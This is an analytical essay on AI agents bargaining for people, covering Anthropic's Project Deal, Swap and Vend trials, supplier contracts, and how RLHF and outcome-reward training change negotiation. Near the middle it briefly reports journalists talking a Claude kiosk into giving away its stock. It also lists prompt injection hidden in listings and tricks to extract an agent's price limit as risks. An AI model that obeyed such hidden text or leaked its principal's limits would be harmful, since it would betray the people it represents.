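Gender and personality were among the predictors of results, although the agents had no information about either and these traits could affect the outcome only through the prompts people wrote. *Agentic Interactions* reports that some of these patterns were reversed when people negotiated in person, so a trait that helps someone negotiate in person may hurt them when they write a prompt. The paper calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and suggests that differences in it could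 become a new source of economic inequality.

Better models made little difference to these results. A stronger model can still follow a weak strategy, and no instructions cover every situation. If a seller writes "be firm but fair", the model still has to decide whether to refuse $19,500 in the last round. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the risk that the model fills such gaps according to tendencies that the principal can't see.

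The experiment shows that differences between people can carry over to their agents when people write their own instructions. A specialist negotiating service could remove much of this inequality by writing the strategy itself and asking customers only for their limits. Research on which instructions work would help such a service, including *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports a large tournament of negotiation prompts.

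### If everyone delegated

Zhu and colleagues also had copies of their agent play the chip game without any people. The copies captured 59.5% of the attainable surplus, compared with 53.7% for people without help and 62.1% for groups that could use the delegate. The figures for the copies and for people without help each have a margin of about 2.4 points. If everyone delegated, they might therefore keep most of the gain in this game, but there is no sign that they would increase it. The researchers call their agent superhuman, which is true only in the sense that it beat these players on average. Qian and colleagues' statistical agents captured 73% of the surplus with the same number of colours.

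Delegation can't raise everyone's share when price is the only issue. In the Camry sale, each person's agents both buy and sell, so the average bonus can't exceed $2 however well people write their instructions. Someone who writes tougher instructions may earn more at others' expense, but if everyone does so, people may earn less because agents that won't give way will sometimes fail to agree, leaving both sides with nothing.

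An advantage in patience would disappear in the same way. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, the experimental conditions explained less than half of the variation in the buyer's share, and the discount factors in the prompts accounted for about 90% of the explained part. A firm can easily tell its agent to be patient, but so can its supplier. The two firms can't both gain from this, because the advantage in that game depended on being more patient than the other side.

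Widespread delegation could still help if it made trading cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the cost of finding partners, communicating and drawing up contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. For example, a buyer whose agent messages ten bike sellers has an advantage if other buyers message only one. If every buyer has such an agent, each seller receives ten times as many enquiries, most of which lead nowhere, and may stop answering them. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the benefits would outweigh these problems.

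### Small stakes and ready-made preferences

Participants in both experiments could win or lose a few dollars. Someone selling a house might refuse to let an agent accept an offer without asking, or might be more willing to delegate because their own mistakes would be expensive. The share of proposals that players gave to the delegate, 49%, is therefore a poor guide to how often people would use one for an important sale.

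The chip game may also have made the advisor and coach look worse than they are. Players had 60 seconds to propose a trade, a tighter limit than in most car sales, and the model took more than ten seconds to reply. The delegate's reply ended the turn, but players using the advisor still had to read its recommendation and decide what to do, so some may have ignored it because they were short of time.

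In both experiments, the researchers assigned the chip values or the limits for the car, so people didn't have to work out what they wanted, and a good result meant only more money. A real seller may also care about a quick sale or a buyer who will look after the car, and may not think to tell the agent. Only trials with people's own belongings can show how well an agent learns such preferences from a short interview.

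Players also had no reason to care what the others thought of them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the small, even swaps people favour may help to build trust. Trust has no value in a nine-turn game between anonymous players, but it could matter a great deal to a firm that buys from the same supplier every month. The delegate may also have benefited from secrecy, because the other players might have been more suspicious of its offers if they had known that a program made them.

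## Trials with real goods and contracts

In Project Deal, an office market, people bought and sold real belongings through AI agents. Each agent had to learn from a short interview what the person it represented wanted and would accept.

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude asked them what they wanted to sell, their asking price and the lowest they would accept, what they hoped to buy, and how their agent should behave. For a week, the agents took turns in random order on Slack, the company's chat system, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees couldn't intervene. At the end they met to hand over the goods, and each received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

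The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and one employee's agent gave away a day with her dog.

It is hard to say whether one deal per three listings is a good result, because Anthropic didn't have a second group of employees haggle over the same items themselves. A busy market of agents can still do worse than people would, as Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. They repeated classic experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices, with language models in place of people. Prices in the models' markets approached the equilibrium slowly or never reached it, and these markets allocated goods less efficiently than the human ones. Anthropic's office market worked quite differently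 from a double auction, so agents may not have the same weakness there.

The time saved is easier to estimate. Each of the 69 interviews took less than ten minutes, so together they took less than 690 minutes. That is under four minutes of human time per deal, for buyer and seller combined, before the handover. Few colleagues could find each other, discuss a used bike and agree on a price that quickly. For cheap items, the time saved may be worth more than any improvement in the price.

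### A coin toss for each employee

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Employees could watch one market of each type on Slack, but Anthropic didn't tell them how the two differed or which one was real until they had completed a survey.

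Random assignment prevents, on average, differences between employees from biasing the comparison between models. If employees had picked their own models, the keenest hagglers or the people with the best things to sell might have chosen Opus, and their advantages would have been mistaken for the model's. Anthropic also ran two mixed markets, so about half the employees could expect to have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Anthropic could then compare the same person's results under both models, with the same items for sale and the same minimum prices.

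Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users, a gap that would arise by chance about once in a thousand times if the models were equally good. The gap is large, since the average employee took part in only 5.4 deals in the real market, counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller. An item offered by an Opus agent was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

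To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic compared what the same item sold for in different markets, using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four. On average, Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. They are a fifth or more of the median price, $12, but a few expensive items may account for much of the averages. For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. At the average differences, an employee who made three sales and three purchases through Haiku would have ended up about $15 worse off than with Opus.

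The ruby sales also show how a stronger agent can get a better price without arguing better. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down. Some of the $30 gap may therefore come from the opening price and competition among buyers.

The price effects are uncertain because the coin toss decided which model represented each person but not which deals took place. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the estimates could overstate how much better they bargained. Comparing average prices gives even weaker evidence. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model estimated in the same-item comparison, possibly because Haiku's users bought more expensive things.

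### Who paid for the advantage

The two extra deals are more interesting than the better prices, because a sale that would not otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. If each Haiku agent simply missed two worthwhile deals, replacing half of the 69 Opus agents with Haiku should have reduced the total by about 36 deals, since every deal has two parties.

There is no sign of such a loss in Anthropic's totals. It counted 782 transactions across the four markets, 186 of them in the real one, so the other three averaged 199. If the two mixed markets had each had 36 fewer deals than the real market, the second all-Opus market would have needed nearly 300, which seems unlikely. A better explanation is that Opus agents mostly made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

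If so, the experiment measures the benefit of having a stronger agent than one's neighbours, and doesn't show that everyone would make two more deals if everyone upgraded. The simulated supply-chain negotiations support this interpretation, since most of what a seller gained from a better model came out of the buyer's share.

### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

After the trading, Anthropic showed employees what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. They therefore had much more to go on than an ordinary customer, who sees one result. Even so, they gave the deals that Opus agents made an average fairness rating of 4.05 and those that Haiku agents made 4.06. On this scale, 4 means fair to both sides, while 1 and 7 mean unfair to one side or the other. (Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* treats the 4 as a mediocre mark and concludes that the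 agents struggled to get good deals, which misreads the scale.)

The near-identical averages may hide deals that people rated as unfair. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, a Haiku agent that sold too cheaply would push the rating up, and one that paid too much would push it down. The two could cancel out and leave an average of 4 even if people had noticed every bad deal. Separate averages for sales and purchases would show whether this happened. Even then, a deal may not be fair just because both sides call it fair.

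The other survey answers slightly favoured Opus. Employees rated their satisfaction with Opus deals 0.22 points higher than with Haiku deals on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Both differences could easily be due to chance. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference.

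Anthropic writes that the people with weaker agents "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage, and adds that it did not design the experiment to explore the question in depth. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* states that they "had no idea they were losing out", which a survey of this size cannot establish.

Still, few people were likely to notice a difference of two or three dollars on a sale, which matters much less than whether the agent found something its principal wanted. Someone could sensibly prefer the Haiku result because it included a better lamp, even at a worse price. The person whose agent sold the bike for $38 could at least see that it had sold for $65 in another market, but a seller outside an experiment has no such comparison.

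Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on the agents' quality and on how people weigh better decisions against less effort. Customers can tell immediately how much effort an agent saves them, but they can judge its quality only if they have something to compare the result with. A firm that makes thousands of purchases a year could split them between two agents and compare average prices. A household selling one car can't do that, so it would have to rely on someone else's tests. If nobody ran or published such tests, a provider could switch its customers to a cheaper model and few would leave.

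### Asking an agent to be nice or to lowball

The employees gave their agents different instructions about bargaining style. One asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another reminded Claude that he would be dealing with coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". Claude later read all the interviews and classified the employees by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

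After Anthropic accounted for asking and minimum prices, sellers who gave their agents aggressive instructions got only about $1 more per item than other sellers, a difference that could easily be chance. Without that adjustment the gap was about $6, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The table compares the estimates for aggressive instructions with those for the stronger model. The figures in brackets are the probabilities of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real effect.

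| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (5.7%) | +5.2 points (43%) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (3.0%) | about +$1 (27.5%) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (1.5%) | +$0.56 (77.8%) |

People with more valuable things to sell may also have been more inclined to bargain hard. In that case, the $6 reflects the goods, and Anthropic was right to remove it by adjusting for asking prices. But naming a high price is also one of the main things an aggressive seller does. If some of the extra $26 in asking prices was a bargaining tactic, the adjustment removed part of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure. Assigning instructions at random would have avoided this problem, but Anthropic randomized only the models and let employees choose their own instructions.

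The estimates of how instructions affected prices are too imprecise to firmly support Anthropic's conclusion that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions in this experiment. Calculated from the reported probability, the margin of error for aggressive buyers is roughly $4. They may have paid up to $4 more per item than other buyers, or up to $3 less, which would be a bigger saving than Opus achieved.

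Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues, who found that the instructions people wrote for their car-trading agents accounted for much of the difference in results. Both findings can be true, because a detailed plan could matter a great deal even if a request to be tough does not. Participants in the Camry experiment wrote a whole strategy and could test it as often as they liked. Anthropic's employees mentioned a style in a brief conversation, which Claude turned into a prompt, and the analysis considered only whether that style was aggressive.

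Price is also a poor measure of success for the man who didn't want to seem like a haggler. If his agent accepted $2 less and his colleagues were pleased, it did what he asked.

### Trading books on five minutes' acquaintance

One employee discovered at pickup that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste correctly but didn't know he had the board. Asking him before closing the deal would have prevented the mistake, but Anthropic had ruled out such questions for the experiment. Anthropic notes that it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

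Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much agents fail to learn about their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy over the summer. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could score the agents. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs of books.

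Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent ordered 27 or 28 of them correctly, about five more than it would have by guessing. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each thinks its principal will prefer the other's. If each judgement is right 61% of the time and the errors are independent, both people gain in only 37% of swaps. In 48%, one gains and the other loses, and in 15% both lose. Real agents probably do better, since they should make fewer mistakes when one book suits a person much better than another. Even so, an agent with so little information can trade skilfully and still get a book its principal likes less.

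In practice, an agent has to learn about both the person it represents and the person on the other side. Anthropic reports that the agents in its trial traded well, and attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about their principals. Liu and colleagues' simulated shopping agents knew their principals' preferences exactly but still left a third of the surplus unused, mainly because they failed to discover what the other side wanted.

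Anthropic then repeated each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. This tested instructions better than Project Deal did, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so a keen haggler with expensive goods could not distort the comparison by asking for an aggressive agent. Again, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

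How far this generalises depends on the models and instructions compared. Two models of similar strength may well differ less than a careless prompt and a careful one. Repeating the markets reduces the influence of luck but adds no new readers or books. If missing information caused most of the loss, a stronger model or a better bargaining style could not have recovered much of it, but a longer chat might have, as might letting the agent ask "Have you read this one?" before agreeing to a swap.

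### A market among colleagues

The people in both trials had little reason to cheat each other. The volunteers in Project Deal were colleagues at Anthropic, traded with a budget the company had given them, and were willing to let AI bargain for them. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. That figure is promising for a new product, but it comes from volunteers who work for the company that makes it.

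Every agent was also a version of Claude, which may have softened the bargaining. The agent that bought the ping-pong balls had its principal's permission to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It offered $3 and explained that it was Claude. The seller's agent welcomed the offer and said it was delighted that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another developer might have haggled, though nobody knows whether the seller could have got more.

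People behave differently when they try to beat an agent. In an earlier trial called Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its staff, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claude refused requests for harmful items but was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it passed up the sale. Late in 2025, Claude also ran a kiosk in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, starting with $1,000. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

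These shops show a risk that doesn't appear in a market of cooperative colleagues, although they ran on older models and one agent facing a crowd of pranksters is an extreme case. A hostile seller could try to trick a buyer's agent into revealing its limit, or hide text in a listing that makes the agent act against its instructions (prompt injection). Anthropic lists both tricks among the dangers of a real market, and says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. In August 2026, it wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* that what interactions between agents would look like at scale was still very uncertain.

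Anthropic was also studying its own models and its own staff. It sells the stronger model, so it benefits from the finding that people do better with that model, though less from the finding that customers may not notice the difference. Anthropic published the data and full regression results for Project Deal, so outsiders can check the calculations. They would need to run a new market to learn whether the results hold for strangers or for other developers' models.

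### Contracts with suppliers

Large firms already use AI to negotiate with suppliers that have their own profits to protect. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier deals too numerous for any human team, and that the resulting contracts are binding. This trade publication's account shows that some firms trust software with real authority, but it is not evidence that the software gets good terms.

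When a firm has many small contracts, an agent can be worth using even if it negotiates worse than any of the firm's staff, because the staff would not have negotiated those contracts at all. Suppose a firm buys $50,000 of goods a year from each of 2,000 small suppliers. A 1% discount from one supplier is worth $500. If negotiating it takes two days of a buyer's time at $400 a day, the negotiation costs $800, so the firm will renew the contract on the old terms. An agent that costs a few dollars per negotiation and wins the discount from half the suppliers saves the firm $500,000 a year.

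A discount of this kind comes out of the suppliers' profits, but other deals with a similar discount can benefit both sides. Suppose a supplier borrows at 12% a year and the firm at 5%. If the firm pays a $50,000 invoice 60 days sooner, the supplier saves about $986 in interest and the firm loses about $411. In return, the supplier could give a 1.5% discount, or $750, which would leave the supplier $236 better off and the firm $339 better off. The firm's accounts would show a saving of 1.5% on purchases, just as they would if the supplier had cut its price only because it feared losing a large customer.

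Savings announced by the firm or its software vendor are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent negotiates. Both have reasons to choose a starting price that makes the savings look large. A retailer of Walmart's size can also get concessions from a small supplier through its size alone, and might have got the same ones by sending a standard letter.

A firm could measure the agent's contribution with the same method as Project Deal. When contracts come up for renewal, it could randomly assign some suppliers to the agent, some to a human buyer and the rest to a standard renewal offer. It would compare prices, payment terms, staff time, late deliveries and how many suppliers would still sell to it a year later. The last two matter because a supplier that has given up too much may cut corners or leave, and the savings reported at signing would not reflect either.

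## Experiments on training: RLHF and reward for good deals

Anthropic's office markets showed that the choice of model affects the price an agent gets, but they didn't show which part of a model's training is responsible. RLHF may make a model a softer bargainer because it trains the model to write answers that people rate highly. Outcome-reward training instead rewards the model for getting a good deal, so it should make the model bargain harder.

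### How raters' preferences could change a bargainer

Suppose the bike's seller has received a bid of $55, and a rater compares two replies written for the seller. One politely repeats the asking price of $75. The other thanks the buyer and offers to meet in the middle. The rater never learns what the bike sold for, so they may well prefer the friendlier reply. RLHF then makes the model more likely to write such replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

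Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a formula for the ideal result of this process. If the base model gives an answer with probability p, and the answer's predicted rating is r, the adjusted model gives it with a probability proportional to

p · e^(r/β),

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model playing the seller holds firm 40% of the time, offers to split the difference 40% of the time, and bluffs about its lowest price 20% of the time. If the ratings are 0, 1 and −1 and β is 0.5, the adjusted model splits the difference 87% of the time, holds firm 12% of the time and almost never bluffs. Raters don't have to object to firmness for this to happen. They only have to like compromise somewhat better.

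If RLHF makes a model concede early, its principal's share should fall. The joint surplus shouldn't fall when price is the only issue, and it could rise because fewer worthwhile deals would fail. A habit of splitting evenly would hurt principals in a strong position and help those in a weak one. It would reduce the joint surplus only when the parties have several issues to trade, as in the two-issue job offer. A model that won't bluff should earn less against an opponent that bluffs, but two models that won't bluff could complete sales that two bluffers would miss.

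RLHF could also help the principal, because raters tend to reward answers that follow instructions, such as an instruction to respect a budget.

### Base and aligned models as predictors of people

Shapira and colleagues tested whether alignment changes how models predict people will act in a negotiation. They compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers. The aligned models had usually learned from example answers as well as from raters' preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

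The human data consisted of 10,050 decisions people made in games against language models. In 1,788 of them, a person accepted or rejected a division of a sum that shrank with each round, as in Rubinstein's model. Another 1,182 came from haggling over a price. The rest came from a game in which buyers decide whether to trust a seller's claims about quality, and from two simple games that people played for ten rounds. The researchers gave each model the game up to the person's decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They counted the model whose probabilities correlated better with the real decisions as the better predictor.

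| Human decisions | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a shrinking sum | 75 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Trusting a seller's claims | 32 | 4 |
| Simple games over ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The last two rows use separate human data. The haggling row includes only 26 of the 120 pairs because the researchers dropped comparisons in which a model put too little probability on the permitted answers or neither model predicted well. The base models still had the advantage when the researchers changed these cut-offs. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base version's correlation with human decisions in the division game was typically 0.36 higher.

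Aligned models did better in the first round of the bargaining games, winning 61 comparisons to 32 when people divided a sum. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues explain this by the aligned models' bias towards how people think one ought to behave. Ideas about how one ought to behave are a good guide to a first decision, but later decisions also depend on grudges, favours and reputation. Base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons when the models were asked to take on a selfish persona.

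This fits the idea that alignment makes models predict that people will bargain more reasonably than they do. However, a model that predicts people better won't necessarily earn more for its principal, because a perfect imitation of an average haggler would only earn an average haggler's results.

Better predictions could still be useful to an agent that can use them. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $30, and the buyer has an 80% chance of accepting an offer of $60 and a 50% chance of accepting $70. Offering $60 earns the seller an average of $24 above the minimum, and offering $70 earns $20. An agent that estimates the chance of acceptance at $70 to be 65% will choose that offer and make $4 less on average. Shapira and colleagues' results don't establish that base models would avoid this mistake, because a model's probabilities can correlate well with people's decisions and still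 all be too high.

### Training a model towards human tactics

If alignment moves models away from how people negotiate, further training on human conversations might move them back. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private and can break their promises.

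The researchers used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. All eight correlated with gaining territory in the same year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains, because an alliance that is going well produces both friendly messages and new territory.

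Li and colleagues then had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, reply to messages from 1,000 points in these games. Their mix of tactics differed from people's. Fine-tuning the models on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining territory made their style more human-like, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The models remained less human-like in sharing personal thoughts and giving reassurance.

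The researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more games. A model could easily learn to give compliments as successful players do without learning when to trust an ally.

### The missing comparison

A direct test of RLHF would compare what the same principals earn when the same model bargains for them before and after this training. We found no such study, though one may exist. The view that RLHF makes models poor negotiators is therefore based mostly on how models behave after alignment training.

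Some of that behaviour looks like the predicted softness. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an aligned Qwen3 model with a budget of $56 for a beauty product. The model opened at $50 and, when the seller asked for $60, immediately offered all $56. Raters' preferences may have caused this, or the model may just have been bad at bargaining, and its base version might have done the same.

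Alignment doesn't rule out hard bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, another aligned model, opened at about three times its cost when selling and won 77% of the surplus in completed deals.

Testing the effect of RLHF directly is hard because a base model may write both sides of the conversation or ignore the format for offers. Researchers could first train the base model briefly on example negotiations, then compare versions with and without RLHF. Otherwise they might mistake better instruction-following for better bargaining.

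### How a model learns from the deals it makes

Outcome-reward training replaces the raters with a formula. For a buyer, Liu, Chen and colleagues use

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost),

which is the buyer's share of the surplus when there is a bargaining zone. With the bike's invented limits of $80 and $30, a price of $45 earns 35/50, or 0.7.

The reward alone doesn't reveal whether the agent bargained well, because some sellers are easier than others. The usual method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), therefore has the model negotiate the same case several times and compares the results. Each negotiation gets an *advantage*:

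advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the agent buys the bike four times, at $35, $45, $55 and $65. The rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6, and their standard deviation is the square root of (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.224. The first deal's advantage is therefore (0.9 − 0.6)/0.224, or about 1.34. The last column of the table shows what happens if the fourth negotiation fails and gets a reward of 0.

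| Negotiation | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the fourth fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $35 | 0.9 | +1.34 | +1.12 |
| Deal at $45 | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.52 |
| Deal at $55 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| Deal at $65, or no deal | 0.3, or 0 | −1.34 | −1.57 |

Training then makes the words the agent used in negotiations with a positive advantage more likely, and those it used in negotiations with a negative advantage less likely. In the simplest version, every word in a negotiation gets the same advantage, so a clumsy message also becomes more likely if the negotiation ended in a good deal. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that case.

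### What outcome-reward training achieved

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle over everyday products, while Bergemann and colleagues trained models to both buy and sell. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The scores in the table aren't comparable between rows. Those in the second row are shares of the surplus in completed deals.

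| Study | Models and parameters | Opponent in training | Before and after, same opponent | Before and after, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | A copy of the untrained model | 0.01 → 0.77 | GPT-5.4: −0.27 → 0.41 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion | GPT-4.1 | Small buyer: 22% → 20%; large seller: 39% → 40% | o3-mini: small buyer 11% → 12%; large seller 33% → 38% |
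| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4, 2.3 to 31 billion | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | – | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra: gains of 0.001 to 0.089 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues report by far the largest gain. Their buyer received a reward of 0 for a failed negotiation and −1 for offering more than its budget or breaking the format. On 128 products it hadn't seen in training, it closed 92% of negotiations, up from 73% before training, and won 84% of the surplus in those deals, up from 24%. It also almost stopped exceeding its budget. GPT-5.4, the best untrained buyer, scored 0.40 against the same seller.

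During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which raised its reward until sellers began to walk away. It then opened a little higher, and the deal rate recovered. In the second half of training, its opening offers fell again and conversations grew longer, but the deal rate stayed near 90%. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this last stage to more sophisticated persuasion, though a buyer that had only learned to keep repeating low offers could produce the same pattern.

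They also tested the trained buyer against sellers who begged, insulted it or refused to concede, and it beat the other models each time. They suggest that ordinary models give in to begging out of "artificial empathy", but their figures offer little support for this. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.40 with a neutral seller to 0.38 with a begging one, while the trained buyer's fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

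Bergemann and colleagues first trained their models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Against GPT-4.1, this raised the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8%. It also made most of the models more willing to walk away, and the 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. A second stage of training, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO, restored the deal rate but removed nearly all of the gain in surplus share.

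Bergemann and colleagues blame the return to easier terms on the reward in the second stage, which gave points for using the software correctly, making consistent offers and winning a larger share of the surplus, but none for walking away from a bad deal. Easier terms made sense for the larger seller because they won it more surplus per attempt. After imitation, it closed only 49.3% of its deals. Even if it had won 68% of the surplus in those deals, the highest figure reported for any group of sellers at that stage, it would have won only 34% of the attainable surplus per attempt. After GRPO, it won 40.2% of the surplus in its deals and closed 99% of them, or about 40% of the attainable surplus per attempt.

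A bias towards closing deals can't fully explain the smaller buyer's results. After imitation, it closed about 70% of negotiations and won roughly 28% of the attainable surplus per attempt. After GRPO, which was meant to increase that surplus, it won 20.4% per deal, so it would have earned less per attempt even if it had closed every deal. The other parts of the reward or unstable training may be responsible.

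The same reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a harmful deal. When no deal could benefit both sides, the smaller seller still made one in 4% of negotiations with o3-mini before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after GRPO. The −1 penalty used by Liu, Chen and colleagues is a simple remedy.

Tabacof and Joglekar tested whether model size affects how much training helps. Their sellers scored from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, and −0.3 for no deal. With identical training settings, the gain was 0.001 for the smallest model, 0.023 for the next, 0.063 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.078 for the largest. Larger models gained more, but each model was trained only once and the two smallest have a different design from the others, so these results don't establish that size caused the difference.

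The gains also depended on the training settings. When the researchers tripled the *learning rate*, which controls how much each round of training changes the model, the second-smallest model gained 0.089, slightly more than the largest. The 12-billion-parameter seller reached 0.601 this way, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 in the same role. It had already scored 0.525 before training, so only part of its lead over Claude came from the reward.

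Training the smallest model at ten times the original rate raised its average score by 0.050, but its results as a seller depended more on the opponent. It scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude, while the gap for other versions of the same model was at most 0.079. Its training partners were also GPT models, so it may have learned habits that work mainly on them.

All of these opponents were language models. Agents often accept the first proposal they receive, and some of the trained agents learned to make extreme opening offers. Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller named contract terms in its first message 26% of the time before training and 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. A human car dealer might end the conversation after such an opening.

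### Who pays for the gains

Rewarding an agent for one side's price mainly teaches it to claim value, though it may also learn to complete more sales that are worthwhile. For example, training raised the deal rate of Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller from 60.5% to 75.0%, but GPT-5.4 closed 91.4% of deals as the buyer against the same seller.

If nearly all the test cases had a price both sides could accept, the trained buyer won about 41% of the attainable surplus on average, the seller got 34%, and the other 25% was lost when negotiations failed. With GPT-5.4 as the buyer, the buyer won 18%, the seller got 73%, and 9% was lost. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained buyer therefore raised the share of the buyer's principal by 23 points and lowered that of the seller's principal by 39. If many buyers used such agents, the losses from failed negotiations could become serious.

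Contracts with several terms leave more room for both sides to gain. Tabacof and Joglekar compared contracts that their sellers closed both before and after training. For the two larger models at the original learning rate, the buyer's loss was about 90% as large as the seller's gain, so the sum of the two scores hardly changed. At triple that rate, the loss was only about half the gain, and the sum rose. A selfish reward can therefore teach an agent to create some value. Each side's score runs from its own worst contract to its own best, so the sum doesn't measure money.

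Selfish training does the most damage when each side can gain by demanding more, whatever the other does. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), using games such as dividing hats, books and balls. Suppose, in a simpler version, that Ann and Bob are dividing ten hats and ten books. Each hat is worth 10 points to Ann and 1 to Bob, and each book is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Bob. Both say how many hats and books they want, and if their requests for either item add up to more than ten, they split that item in proportion to their requests.

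If each asks only for the items they value most, both get 100 points. If Ann asks for everything and Bob only for the books, she gets 105 and he gets 50. If both ask for everything, each gets 55. When Piche and colleagues trained several models with an ordinary reward for their own points, the models consistently became greedy and got low payoffs. These greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an aligned model that cooperated too readily.

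### Rewarding the joint surplus

An alternative is to reward the sum of both sides' gains. In the two-issue job offer, this would favour trading the issues over splitting them. But in the bike sale, the price doesn't affect the joint surplus. All four deals in the GRPO example would earn equal rewards and have zero advantage, so the buyer's agent would learn to close the sale but not to bargain for $35 rather than $79, and few buyers would choose such an agent. A reward based on Nash's product of the two gains would push the price towards $55.

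An agent that always maximises the joint total is also easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues' method, *Advantage Alignment*, teaches reciprocity. It adds a term to the agent's advantage that favours helping the other side if the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages it if the agent has been doing badly. In their games, agents trained this way earned higher joint payoffs than ordinarily trained agents and resisted greedy opponents. Training requires knowing both sides' rewards, but using the finished agent doesn't. The method also depends on repeated dealings, so it suits a firm and its regular supplier better than two strangers trading a bike.

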